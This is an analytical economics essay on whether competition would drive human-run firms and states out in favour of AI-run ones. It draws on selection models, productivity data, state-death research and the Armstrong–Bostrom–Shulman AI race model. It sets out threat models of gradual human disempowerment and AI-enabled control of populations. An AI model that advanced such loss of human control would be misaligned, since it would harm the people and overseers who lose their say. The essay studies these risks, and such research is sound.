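Real firms may fare worse than the model's players. A golfer who has a bad week can enter the next tournament at full strength, whereas a firm that stops investing may fall further behind by the next year.

Second prizes can keep weak competitors trying. Babington and colleagues describe a three-player model by Szymanski and Valletti in which the two weaker players, faced with an overwhelmingly strong one, compete with each other for second place. Professional golf offers such prizes, with 18% of a tournament's prize money going to the winner, 10.8% to the runner-up and 0.2% to the player in seventieth place. An insurer that splits its claims work between two suppliers, instead of giving it all to one, also creates a second prize, and human-run firms could then compete for the smaller contract.

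## How quickly markets eliminate less efficient firms

Selection intensity describes what happens to losing firms over time, which can't be inferred from how a market divides its rewards in one year. Two claims firms might split the business 52–48, but if only the larger one can borrow to expand, the smaller may eventually disappear. An architecture competition gives its whole prize to one practice, yet the others carry on as before. Selection intensity depends partly on how sharply buyers respond to a difference in performance in a single round, which the contest exponent r describes. It also depends on how many rounds a year contains and on whether losing one leaves a firm weaker in the next.

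Let h be the human-run share of a market, so that h/(1 − h) is the odds of human-run to AI-run output. If AI-run output grows faster than human-run output by a constant rate λ, the odds shrink exponentially:

h(t)/(1 − h(t)) = [h(0)/(1 − h(0))] · e^(−λt), where λ = s · d

Here s is selection intensity and d is the performance difference, measured as the natural logarithm of the cost gap. The two claims firms have a cost gap of 1.1, so d is about 0.1. If s is 0.5, λ is about 0.05, and AI-run output grows roughly five percentage points a year faster. If s is 5, λ is about 0.5.

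When the human-run share falls from 90% to 10%, the odds fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so this takes 4.39/λ years, or about 88 years if λ is 0.05 and about 9 years if it is 0.5. At the slower rate, human-run firms would still have 55% of the market after forty years.

### Why economists expected markets to select

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists stop assuming that firms maximise profit and instead treat the economy as a mechanism that selects among firms. In his illustration, travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no driver planned a route.

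In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), Alchian says that firms that make a profit survive, even if they could have earned more, and firms that make losses disappear. The reviewing firm, whose cost is $11 a claim, therefore survives at a price of $11.50 and fails at $10.50. The price depends on how much capacity its cheaper rivals have built, so the firm could become unprofitable without any change in its own costs.

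Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, arguing that economists could treat firms as if they maximised returns, because a firm that didn't would lose resources. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian similarly. In their view, he denied that real firms are rational maximisers but thought economists could model them as if they were, because markets "adopt" the firms that fit best.

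Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that firms, unlike animals, can change on purpose. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter included this in their model in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In it, firms follow routines, profitable firms expand, and firms with poor results look for better routines, often by copying other firms. A costly routine can then disappear even if every firm that used it stays open, and for a human-run producer the routine at risk is human review.

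Winter had doubted since the 1960s that selection would leave only efficient firms. A better routine spreads only if the firms that have it keep to it long enough for selection to act on the results, and put their profits into growth. A well-run family firm whose owners don't want a second factory leaves room for less efficient firms. New firms with bad routines also keep entering the market, and conditions may change before selection has eliminated the inefficient ones. Some of these doubts apply less to AI-run producers, because software repeats a routine exactly and a firm that runs on it can expand by renting computing power.

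### What factory records show

Economists have used government data on individual factories to see how much inefficiency persists in markets. Syverson (2004) compared plants within narrowly defined American industries in the 1977 Census of Manufactures. In the average industry, the plant at the 75th percentile produced nearly twice as much value per worker as the plant at the 25th. Some of that gap reflects better equipment. Brown, Dinlersoz and Earle (2016), citing the same study, report that total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital and materials, was about 50% higher at the 75th percentile than at the 25th.

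In an industry such as saw blade manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically gets almost twice as much output from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, gives an average ratio of 1.92 for the United States and cites ratios above 5 for China and India.

If both plants pay the same for their inputs, a ratio of 1.92 means that one has nearly double the other's unit costs, so the reviewing firm's 10% disadvantage is small by comparison. The comparison isn't exact, because most of these data record revenue instead of physical output, which makes a plant that charges more for a better product look more productive. But Syverson notes that the spread is even larger in studies that count physical units, since efficient producers tend to charge less.

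These figures are hard to reconcile with the premise that market selection eliminates firms over a small added cost. Inefficiency can still be harmful, since some of the plants at the bottom are in the process of closing. According to Syverson, studies of nearly every country, period and industry find that more productive firms are more likely to survive. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, he also calls productivity one of the best predictors of a business's survival and growth.

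Inefficient plants last partly because they often improve. Syverson reports that a plant's productivity in one year predicts its productivity in the next with a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8, so on average 20% to 40% of a productivity gap closes each year. Measurement error makes gaps appear to close faster than they do. Suppose s is 0.5 and a group of producers starts with half the market and the 1.92 disadvantage. Their share falls to 10% in under seven years if the gap never closes, but levels off at about 16% if a fifth of the remaining gap closes each year.

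Economists have also estimated how much productivity growth comes from replacing less productive firms rather than improving them. Lentz and Mortensen, whose study Syverson summarises, estimated a model on Danish firms and attributed about 75% of growth to workers moving to innovating firms. A third of that came from firms opening and closing, and the rest from some firms growing while others shrank. In American retailing in the 1990s, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in 2006, virtually all growth in labour productivity came from new, more productive shops displacing worse ones, and branches of national chains contributed disproportionately. Retailing is perhaps the closest precedent for AI-run production, because a chain can copy a shop format that works.

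Across the American economy, though, selection seems to have weakened. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that the shocks to firms' productivity have become more varied, while employment responds less to productivity than it used to. In the terms used above, d has probably risen and s has fallen. In an earlier version of the study, the response among young high-tech firms after 2000 was about half of its 1990s peak in manufacturing and two thirds of its peak across the economy. Halving s doubles the time a given decline takes. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions how to interpret the comparison, because the later period includes the 2008–09 recession and the earlier one includes no similar downturn.

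Bad management persists too. In a study published in 2007, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen used interviews with managers to score 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as tracking output and rewarding good work. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more likely to survive, yet many firms scored very badly. Very low scores were more common where competition was weak and where a family had handed control to the eldest son. In a later experiment, Bloom and other colleagues gave Indian textile plants free consulting, and productivity rose 17% in the first year. The owners hadn't adopted the practices earlier mainly because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would help.

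### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

Evidence on AI itself mostly compares firms that use it with firms that don't, rather than AI-run producers with human-run ones. A firm that uses AI may have delegated very little to it, for example if its staff only draft letters with a chatbot. In the American census survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), only 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment.

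AI users report only a small advantage. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in four countries. Over 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity in the previous three years (nine in ten in another version of the paper). On average, the firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* estimates that AI raises labour productivity in European firms by 4%, with no change in employment in the short run. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found that adopters of digital technologies tend to be more productive, but that part of the difference comes from their skills and existing technology.

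AI adoption at first lowered productivity in American manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined census surveys of tens of thousands of plants and firms. Plants one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.3% less productive than otherwise similar plants. For the small group of plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, the estimated loss was 44%, which McElheran and colleagues do not regard as typical. Losses were concentrated in older plants, where about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked, including having shop-floor employees review performance figures. People's involvement in those plants had been worth its cost, which counts against the cost premise.

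Firms that used AI early and survived then grew faster. Greater AI use in 2017 was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over the next four years, while the whole sector shrank by 1.5%. But the comparison leaves out early adopters that had closed by 2021, so it probably overstates AI's benefits. It also gives no closure rate for firms that did not adopt AI, which would be the most useful figure here. There was little sign of the best firms pulling ahead before adoption. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

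A study by Ramp and Revelio Labs, which Ellison (2026) describes, followed 21,599 American firms and found that those spending roughly $30 or more per employee per month on AI increased their headcount by 10.2% in the two years after adoption. If firms without AI did not grow, and if headcount tracked output, λ would be about 0.049, and non-users' market share would take about 90 years to fall from 90% to 10%. Both assumptions are guesses. The true λ would be lower if firms that are already growing buy more software, and it may be higher because a firm that automates heavily can grow without hiring.

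These numbers may also understate what comes later. Syverson expects firms to spend years retraining staff and redesigning work before AI's gains show up, and for some earlier technologies that phase lasted well over a decade. Larger firms with more accumulated know-how may finish first. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) suggests that AI could therefore widen productivity differences even when every firm can buy the same models.

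### A rival that is several times cheaper

A defender of the selection premise can reply that all this evidence concerns gaps that were small or that firms could close. A badly run textile plant, for example, can hire a consultant. The firm that uses human reviewers can rent its rival's AI system, but it cannot do without reviewers, as its rival does, and remain human-run.

The gap may also grow even if the cost of review stays the same. Suppose review always costs $1 per claim and everything else gets cheaper as AI improves. With s at 0.5, the decline from 90% to 10% speeds up as follows.

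| Cost without review | Cost with review | Cost gap | Years from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $11.00 | 1.1 | 92 |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 2 | 13 |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | 3 | 8 |
| $0.10 | $1.10 | 11 | 4 |

(The first row gives 92 years instead of 88 because the logarithm of 1.1 is slightly less than 0.1.)

This is a serious reply, because weak selection offers little protection once the gap is large. But it assumes that buyers respond to ratios. An insurer saves exactly $1 per claim in every row, and if the average claim is worth $3,000, it may not care much more about that saving in the last row than in the first. The reviewing firm might also cut its own costs by having people check only doubtful files. If one file in twenty needs a person, review costs 5 cents per claim and the gap in the last row falls from 11 to 1.5. Whether the firm is still human-run then depends on who decides which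 files are doubtful.

AI-run firms may also be faster at spreading what they learn among their own sites. Thornton and Thompson studied the American yards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War, and found that a yard gained only 5% to 10% as much from another yard's experience as from its own. Syverson cites this as evidence that firms do learn from each other, but it also shows how slowly know-how used to spread between firms. An AI-run firm could give every site the same improvement overnight, while its rivals would still have to discover it.

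Fiction is the only case here with a very large cost gap, because AI can produce a book-length text for almost nothing. Ginsburg and Dhillon (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. Books with more than 25% AI text made up a large part of the catalogue but a smaller part of sales, so their huge cost advantage had not driven other books out of the market in three years. But the AI-heavy books' share of sales was growing, and they were taking top-ranked positions from books with no detected AI text.

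Revenue per selling book also fell in most genres. This matters under Alchian's condition because falling revenue can push an author with steady costs into a loss long before her kind of book has lost most of the market. Many novelists write at a loss anyway, and formulas based on profit don't account for this. Books without AI text lost the most ground in genres where AI text was common, especially where many titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try another book, so they may switch more easily.

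### Why slow decline is still decline

As long as λ stays above zero, the human-run share keeps falling. At a λ of 0.05, it falls from 90% to 10% in 88 years, and to 0.14% after another 88 years. Long before then, there might be too few human-run firms left to support a training course or a specialist supplier.

The decline may also speed up. Syverson describes a study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner in which Benkard estimated that the company lost almost 40% of its production know-how each year, perhaps mostly because workers left. A claims firm that halves its team of reviewers would probably lose skill as well as capacity, so its remaining reviewers would catch fewer errors for the same money.

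A permanent human-run share needs something that replenishes it. Suppose a fraction m of AI-run business goes back to human-run producers each year, because new firms open or because buyers have had a bad experience. The share then changes at the rate

dh/dt = (1 − h)(m − λh)

and settles at m/λ when m is smaller than λ. If 1% of AI-run business returns each year, human-run producers keep 20% of the market at a λ of 0.05, but only 2% at a λ of 0.5. If nothing returns, weak selection only delays the outcome. Eighty-eight years is ample time to pass a law requiring human review of refused claims, and nine years might be enough, but the firms that profit from unreviewed decisions would have the same years to lobby against it.

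## Whether states that fall behind cease to exist

A law that requires human review lasts only as long as a state enforces it, and states also compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation "might find themselves at a significant disadvantage" against countries that give more power to AI systems. They expect the benefits of moving first to be especially large in military applications, economic planning and diplomacy. This is a claim about relative power, and it leaves open what happens to the weaker country.

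A country that falls behind might cease to exist, as Poland did in 1795 when Austria, Prussia and Russia took the last of its territory. It might lose rank, as Sweden did in the early eighteenth century, and remain a smaller power that runs most of its own affairs. Or it might keep its place by imitating its rivals, as Japan did after 1868, when a new government introduced conscription and built a Western-style army. A human-run country that imitated AI-run rivals would have to hand its decisions to AI systems. It would still exist as a state, so counts of vanished states cannot show how often this happens.

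### War, imitation and the Hanseatic League

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war determines which states survive, most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). To prepare for war, rulers built armies and tax offices, and those who could not keep up lost territory to those who could. Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, a decline of about 0.75% a year. War did not cause all of this decline, since rulers also merged territories by marriage and treaty.

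In Tilly's account, the same competition gave ordinary people leverage, because rulers had to bargain with those whose taxes and service they needed. Building on this, Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education and wider political rights partly to the state's need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. If machines met those needs, rivalry between states would stop pushing rulers to bargain with their citizens, even if no state disappeared.

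Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), compared states to firms in a market and expected them to copy the military methods of the most successful. But he thought that states die far less often than firms. He bet that the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and perhaps even Uganda were more likely to be around in a hundred years than companies such as Ford, IBM and Massey-Ferguson. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without being conquered, and the other five states still exist. If Waltz is right, the pressure to imitate is a greater threat to human-run states than extinction.

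Even imitation can be very slow. Hendrik Spruyt's *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) compares three kinds of organisation that grew out of the medieval expansion of trade: territorial states such as France, the Italian city-states, and the Hanseatic League, an association of northern European trading towns. The three coexisted for centuries. The League held its last general assembly in 1669, and Venice stayed independent until Napoleon took it in 1797.

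Spruyt attributes the eventual success of territorial states only partly to military strength. A king could standardise coins and weights, stop towns from leaving the costs of defence to others, and sign a treaty that bound all his subjects. The Hanseatic League had no clear borders and nobody who could bind every member town, so kings found it an unreliable partner. City-states did better, partly because they looked like small sovereign states from the outside. Human-run countries could face a problem similar to the League's if AI systems negotiated most treaties with one another and would not wait a year for a parliament to ratify, but this is conjecture.

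### Which states died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently in that period. There were about a third as many states then as now, or roughly 65, so around 0.5% of them died each year. At that rate, a state has an even chance of lasting another 135 years. If keeping people in charge tripled the risk, that would fall to 45 years.

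Some of these states did not die by conquest. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on an earlier article by Fazal, counts 50 state deaths between 1816 and 1992, of which 35 were violent. The notes list dissolution and joining a federation as ways a state can die, along with conquest and prolonged occupation.

That earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004), contains the most important finding for the selection premise, which is that the relationship between a state's power and its survival was "tenuous". States did face real danger, but geography explained more of it than weakness did. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because neither rival could credibly promise to leave them alone and each feared that the other would take them first. A poorly armed country far from any such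 rivalry could therefore outlast a better-armed one located between two rivals.

A large caveat to this finding is that Fazal's data leave out many states. Her sample follows the Correlates of War project, a widely used database on wars and states. According to the University of Bremen's *Country codes archive*, the project counts a place as a state before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. That excludes many African and Asian societies that Britain and France conquered. Fazal notes that Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and that such slights often came before an invasion. The statistics therefore miss much of colonial conquest, which may be the closest precedent for a very large gap in military technology.

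### Mild competition or a protective norm

Violent state death virtually stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against taking territory by force, which the founders of the United Nations wrote into its Charter and the United States helped enforce. She adds that nuclear weapons and the memory of the world wars made great powers more cautious, and that trade let countries obtain resources without seizing them. If conquest stopped because it was no longer worthwhile, competition between states has become mild, and weak states are safe while that lasts. But if the norm stopped it, their safety depends on stronger states being willing to punish violations.

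The timing fits both explanations. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, argues that European international law already placed meaningful limits on conquest in the nineteenth century. States still died every few years, so a rule against conquest isn't enough without enforcement or some other reason to obey it. A book by the political scientist Douglas Lemke covers groups that held territory with or without international recognition. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Lemke finds that after 1945 the norm against conquest seems to have lowered death rates more for unrecognised groups than for sovereign states. This fits poorly with the idea that formal statehood protects the weak, although the death rates of unrecognised groups may simply have had further to fall.

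The norm protects borders better than it protects governments. In 1956 the Soviet Union installed a friendlier regime in Hungary without claiming any Hungarian land, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, even though neither country's borders changed. A human-run country could likewise keep its territory while a stronger power chose the people or AI systems that governed it.

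Safe borders can also harm the people inside them. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that fixed borders freed the rulers of weak states from preparing for invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could focus on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army. This is Tilly's argument in reverse, since a ruler who faces no foreign threat has one less reason to bargain with his citizens.

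Experts disagree about how strong the norm is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it "highly resilient" because most states accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. Fazal wrote the same year, in an essay excerpted by RealClearWorld, that it was crumbling. She warned that other powers may be tempted into wars of conquest if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine, especially if other countries recognise the transfer. Monica Hakimi, interviewed in Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, sees a systemic risk in the growing sense that the United States would not defend existing borders. These views are compatible, because most governments can respect a norm while a few powerful ones stop enforcing it.

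### Conquest with automated forces

Automated forces would reduce the number of soldiers who die in a conquest, which might weaken the norm against conquest, but they would also reduce the number who die helping the victim. A government that would never send its own troops to defend a distant country might send machines, so enforcement could become more common as well.

AI's effect on occupation seems less ambiguous. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and Fazal says that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of their return. Resistance works partly because an occupier needs many people to police the country, and those people can tire or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and autonomous military units would free governments from dependence on such people at home and could let them stop unrest before it has any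 effect. An occupying power could presumably use the same tools abroad, which would make state death harder to reverse.

AI could also make territory more worth conquering. Conquering a rich country makes little economic sense if its wealth lies in the skills of people who can leave or deliberately work badly. AI could shift that wealth towards mines, power stations and data centres that need few workers. Weak countries would then have less economic protection and would depend more on the norm against conquest, when its main enforcer's commitment is already in doubt.

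### A race with one winner

Governments might give up human control because they are afraid of losing a race, even if losers usually survive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. The teams could be companies or countries.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions p between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − p builds its AI first. That AI works with probability p and causes a disaster with probability 1 − p. If it works, the winning team gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to taking fewer precautions.

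Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same p, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth p to the team and losing is worth p(1 − e), so the difference is pe and the expected gain is εpe/μ. The cost is ε/n, the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting precautions when gain and cost are equal:

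p = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

With more teams, each is less likely to win without taking extra risks, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses p = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the least capable teams take the greatest risks. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. The leader sets p to that margin divided by e, taking just enough risk that the runner-up gains nothing by taking more. In both cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if no team had cut precautions.

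The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2 and gives the probability of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

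In this model, ignorance about capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it reduces the danger when enmity is low and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a reckless team can win only if all the teams are weak, which is unlikely with five teams.

Only one team can win this race, but the value of second place depends on e. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. At e = 0.1, a loser gets 90% of what a successful winner gets, and with two teams and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is 5%, down from 42% at e = 1. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from how bad the teams think losing would be. If the fear is of being conquered, the record since 1945 suggests that e should be well below 1 for most countries. A government that cares about rank for its own sake might still behave as if e were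 close to 1.

The model also stops when the first AI appears, but the runner-up might finish its own a few months later. Coming second would then be less bad, but there would be another AI that could go wrong. If two teams each build an AI with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (p = 0.9), and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%, compared with 10% for a single AI.

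### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Neither limits what either country may build. Axios reported the agreement, with the next exchange due by November, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement, covered by The Express Tribune in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026), called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

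The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). That day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force.

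In the model, the dialogue would help most by lowering enmity, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust. Talks that mainly showed each government how close the other was could instead raise the risk of disaster. With two teams at full enmity, that risk rises from 33% to 42% once each team knows the other's capability as well as its own.

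## Differentiated markets and the survival of costlier producers

Firms can escape a race in a way that rival governments usually can't, because they sell to buyers who want different things. The claims example has so far assumed that insurers see no difference between the two firms except price. If some insurers prefer the firm that employs reviewers, that firm can charge more and still keep customers. How much more depends on how strong the preference is and whether a cheaper rival can also satisfy it.

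### Two firms on a line

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling modelled product differences as distances along a line. Buyers are spread evenly along the line, which is one unit long. Each buys one item, and travelling costs them t per unit of distance. The line can also represent taste, in which case t measures how much buyers dislike a product that differs from their ideal. If the human-run firm is at the left end and the AI-run firm at the right, a buyer at the far left would pay up to t more for the human-run firm's product, a buyer at the far right would pay up to t more for the AI-run firm's, and a buyer in the middle has no preference.

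The AI-run firm has a unit cost of c and the human-run firm a unit cost of c + Δ, so Δ is a difference in dollars, whereas the cost gap is a ratio. If the firms charge p_H and p_A, the buyer at distance x from the left end is indifferent when p_H + tx = p_A + t(1 − x). Everyone to the left of that point buys from the human-run firm, which gives it a share of

x = 1/2 + (p_A − p_H)/(2t)

Each firm sets the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. Solving the two conditions together gives

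p_H = c + t + 2Δ/3 and p_A = c + t + Δ/3

The human-run firm passes on two thirds of its extra cost and accepts a lower margin on each sale. The AI-run firm raises its own price because its rival is expensive. The two prices therefore differ by only Δ/3, and the human-run firm's share is

1/2 − Δ/(6t)

For the reviewing firm, Δ is $1. If t is also $1, the firm charges $11.67 while its rival charges $11.33, and it handles a third of the claims. If t is $5, it handles 47%. It loses its last customer only when Δ reaches 3t, which here happens when t falls to about 33 cents.

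*Cost differentials and mixed strategy equilibria in a Hotelling model* (Matsumura and Matsushima, 2008) assumes that travel costs rise with the square of distance, which leaves these shares unchanged when the firms are at the ends. It excludes cases where Δ is greater than t, in which the lower-cost firm could serve even the customer who most prefers its rival at a lower total cost, including travel. A human-run firm whose cost disadvantage lies between t and 3t survives only because its rival charges well above cost.

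This protection is fragile. If anyone can rent the same AI system, several AI-run firms may locate at the right end and compete their price down to c. The human-run firm's best response then gives it a share of 1/4 − Δ/(4t), which reaches zero when Δ equals t. With t at $1, the reviewing firm would lose its entire third of the market. Human-run firms may therefore be safer facing one dominant AI-run rival than many that compete hard with each other.

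### Many products and a fixed cost

Dixit and Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), asked whether markets produce the right variety of goods. Economists still use their description of demand for markets with many differentiated sellers. A product's sales volume is proportional to p^(−σ), where p is its price and σ is the elasticity of substitution between products, so its revenue is proportional to p^(1−σ). A small producer earns the most by charging σ/(σ − 1) times its unit cost. Human-run and AI-run producers apply the same markup, so the ratio of their prices equals the cost gap, g. The revenue of a human-run producer relative to that of an AI-run one is then

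R_H / R_A = g^(1−σ)

If σ is 4, a human-run producer whose costs are 1.1 times its rival's earns 75% as much revenue as the rival. If its costs are twice the rival's, it earns an eighth as much, and if they are 11 times the rival's, less than a thousandth.

Revenue never quite reaches zero in this formula, so a producer without overheads would survive any cost gap. Most producers, however, pay for premises, equipment and accounts whether or not they sell anything. Call this fixed cost f and suppose that it is the same for both kinds of producer. After paying its unit costs, a producer has 1/σ of its revenue left, and it can stay open only if that covers f. If the AI-run rival has k times f left at the same stage, the human-run producer survives as long as

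g ≤ k^(1/(σ−1))

With σ at 4 and k at 8, its unit cost can be up to double its rival's.

*The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity* (Melitz, 2003) models a whole industry around a cutoff of this kind. When the industry opens to trade, the more productive firms start exporting and the least productive have to close, even though they are no less productive than before. Cheap AI-run entrants could have a similar effect. If their number doubled while buyers spent the same total, each producer's revenue would roughly halve. In the example, k would fall from 8 to 4, and the largest cost gap a human-run producer could survive would fall from 2 to about 1.6. The number of AI-made products may therefore matter as much as their cost.

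Staying open is also easier than starting up. In the working-paper version, Melitz (2002) explains that firms with different productivity coexist because each must make an irreversible investment before it learns how productive it will be. A founder who intends to keep people in charge knows before she invests that her costs will be higher. Her firm would have to earn back its setup costs as well as cover its running costs, whereas an existing firm only has to cover its running costs to stay open. Existing human-run firms could therefore survive for years even if no new ones entered the market, though their share would shrink as owners retired.

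The two models give different results if review always costs $1 a claim while everything else gets cheaper. In Hotelling's model, the reviewing firm's share stays the same because Δ is still $1. In Dixit and Stiglitz's model, it collapses because the ratio of the firm's costs to its rivals' rises from 1.1 towards 11. Hotelling's model probably fits insurers better, since they have a given number of claims to settle and would not buy ten times as many settlements if the price fell by 90%. Dixit and Stiglitz's model suits markets like entertainment, where people can spend the same money on far more of whatever has become cheap.

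### How readily buyers switch in practice

*Quantifying the Sources of Firm Heterogeneity* (Hottman, Redding and Weinstein, 2016) estimates σ for 100 product groups, including coffee, ketchup and laundry detergent. It uses data from an average of 55,000 American households a year, which scanned the bar codes on their purchases between 2004 and 2011.

Comparing prices with sales directly would be misleading, because a product that becomes popular may also become more expensive. Hottman and colleagues looked at how each product's price and sales changed from quarter to quarter relative to those of the same firm's best-selling product. They estimated the elasticity between products of the same firm by assuming that the remaining shifts in demand and in cost were unrelated. To estimate the elasticity between firms, they needed changes in a firm's overall price level that did not simply reflect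 changes in its popularity. They isolated these using changes in how unevenly the firm's sales were distributed among its products.

The elasticity between firms had a median of 3.9 and lay between 2.3 and 8.5 in 90% of the product groups. Products of the same firm were closer substitutes, with a median elasticity of 6.9. For twelve of the same product groups, other researchers using quite different methods had produced estimates averaging 3.14, compared with 3.65 for Hottman and colleagues.

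The table combines these elasticities with the survival condition above. It shows the largest cost gap a human-run producer could survive, depending on how much its AI-run rival has left after unit costs.

| Elasticity between firms | Rival has 2 times the fixed cost | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (buyers switch least readily) | 1.7 | 5.9 | 35 |
| 3.9 (median) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
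| 8.5 (buyers switch most readily) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The reviewing firm could survive its gap of 1.1 almost everywhere in the table, though only barely where buyers switch readily and the rival itself earns little. A firm with a gap of 11 would fail everywhere except the top right corner. The table also helps explain why factories with half the productivity of their competitors stay open. At the median elasticity, a plant with the 1.92 disadvantage that Syverson reports would still earn 15% as much revenue as its more productive rival, which may be enough to keep it open if its fixed costs are low.

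These figures are at best a rough guide. They measure how supermarket shoppers responded to ordinary price changes over a few months, so applying them to services, or to a rival that is eleven times cheaper, is a large extrapolation. Elasticities also change over time. Hungerland (2017), in *The Gains from Import Variety in Two Globalisations*, estimated a median elasticity of 3.8 for German imports before the First World War but only 2.5 for recent ones. This suggests that cheaper and wider trade doesn't necessarily make buyers more willing to switch, although the goods Germany imports have changed a great deal in a hundred years.

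Buyers may also like the costlier product more. Hottman and colleagues define a product's appeal as whatever raises its sales at a given price, whether quality or taste. In their model, 10% more appeal cancels out a 10% higher cost. They attribute 50% to 70% of the variation in firms' sales to appeal and less than a quarter to cost. Across firms, average unit cost was almost unrelated to sales, because more appealing products tended to cost more to make.

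This counts against any general rule that the cheapest producer wins. But it gives little reason to think human-run producers would survive, because appeal can come from many things, such as a better recipe or a long advertising campaign, and an AI-run producer could pay for either.

### When firms compete on quality

Economists call products vertically differentiated when they differ in quality, so that every buyer would choose the same one if the prices were equal. Shaked and Sutton (1983) showed in *Natural Oligopolies* that a market for such products may have room for only a limited number of firms.

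Suppose two claims firms have the same unit cost, but one makes fewer mistakes. Insurers value the improvement at amounts spread evenly between $1.00 and $1.80 a claim. Even if the worse firm sells at cost, the better one can charge almost $1 more per claim and win every insurer. It has no reason to go higher, since a premium of $1.10 would raise its profit per claim by 10% but lose an eighth of its customers. The worse firm cannot win any insurer without selling below cost.

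If the values instead ranged from 10 cents to $1.80, the better firm would earn more by charging about 90 cents above cost and leaving almost half of the insurers to its rival. In this simple version, the worse firm sells nothing whenever the highest value any buyer places on quality is less than twice the lowest.

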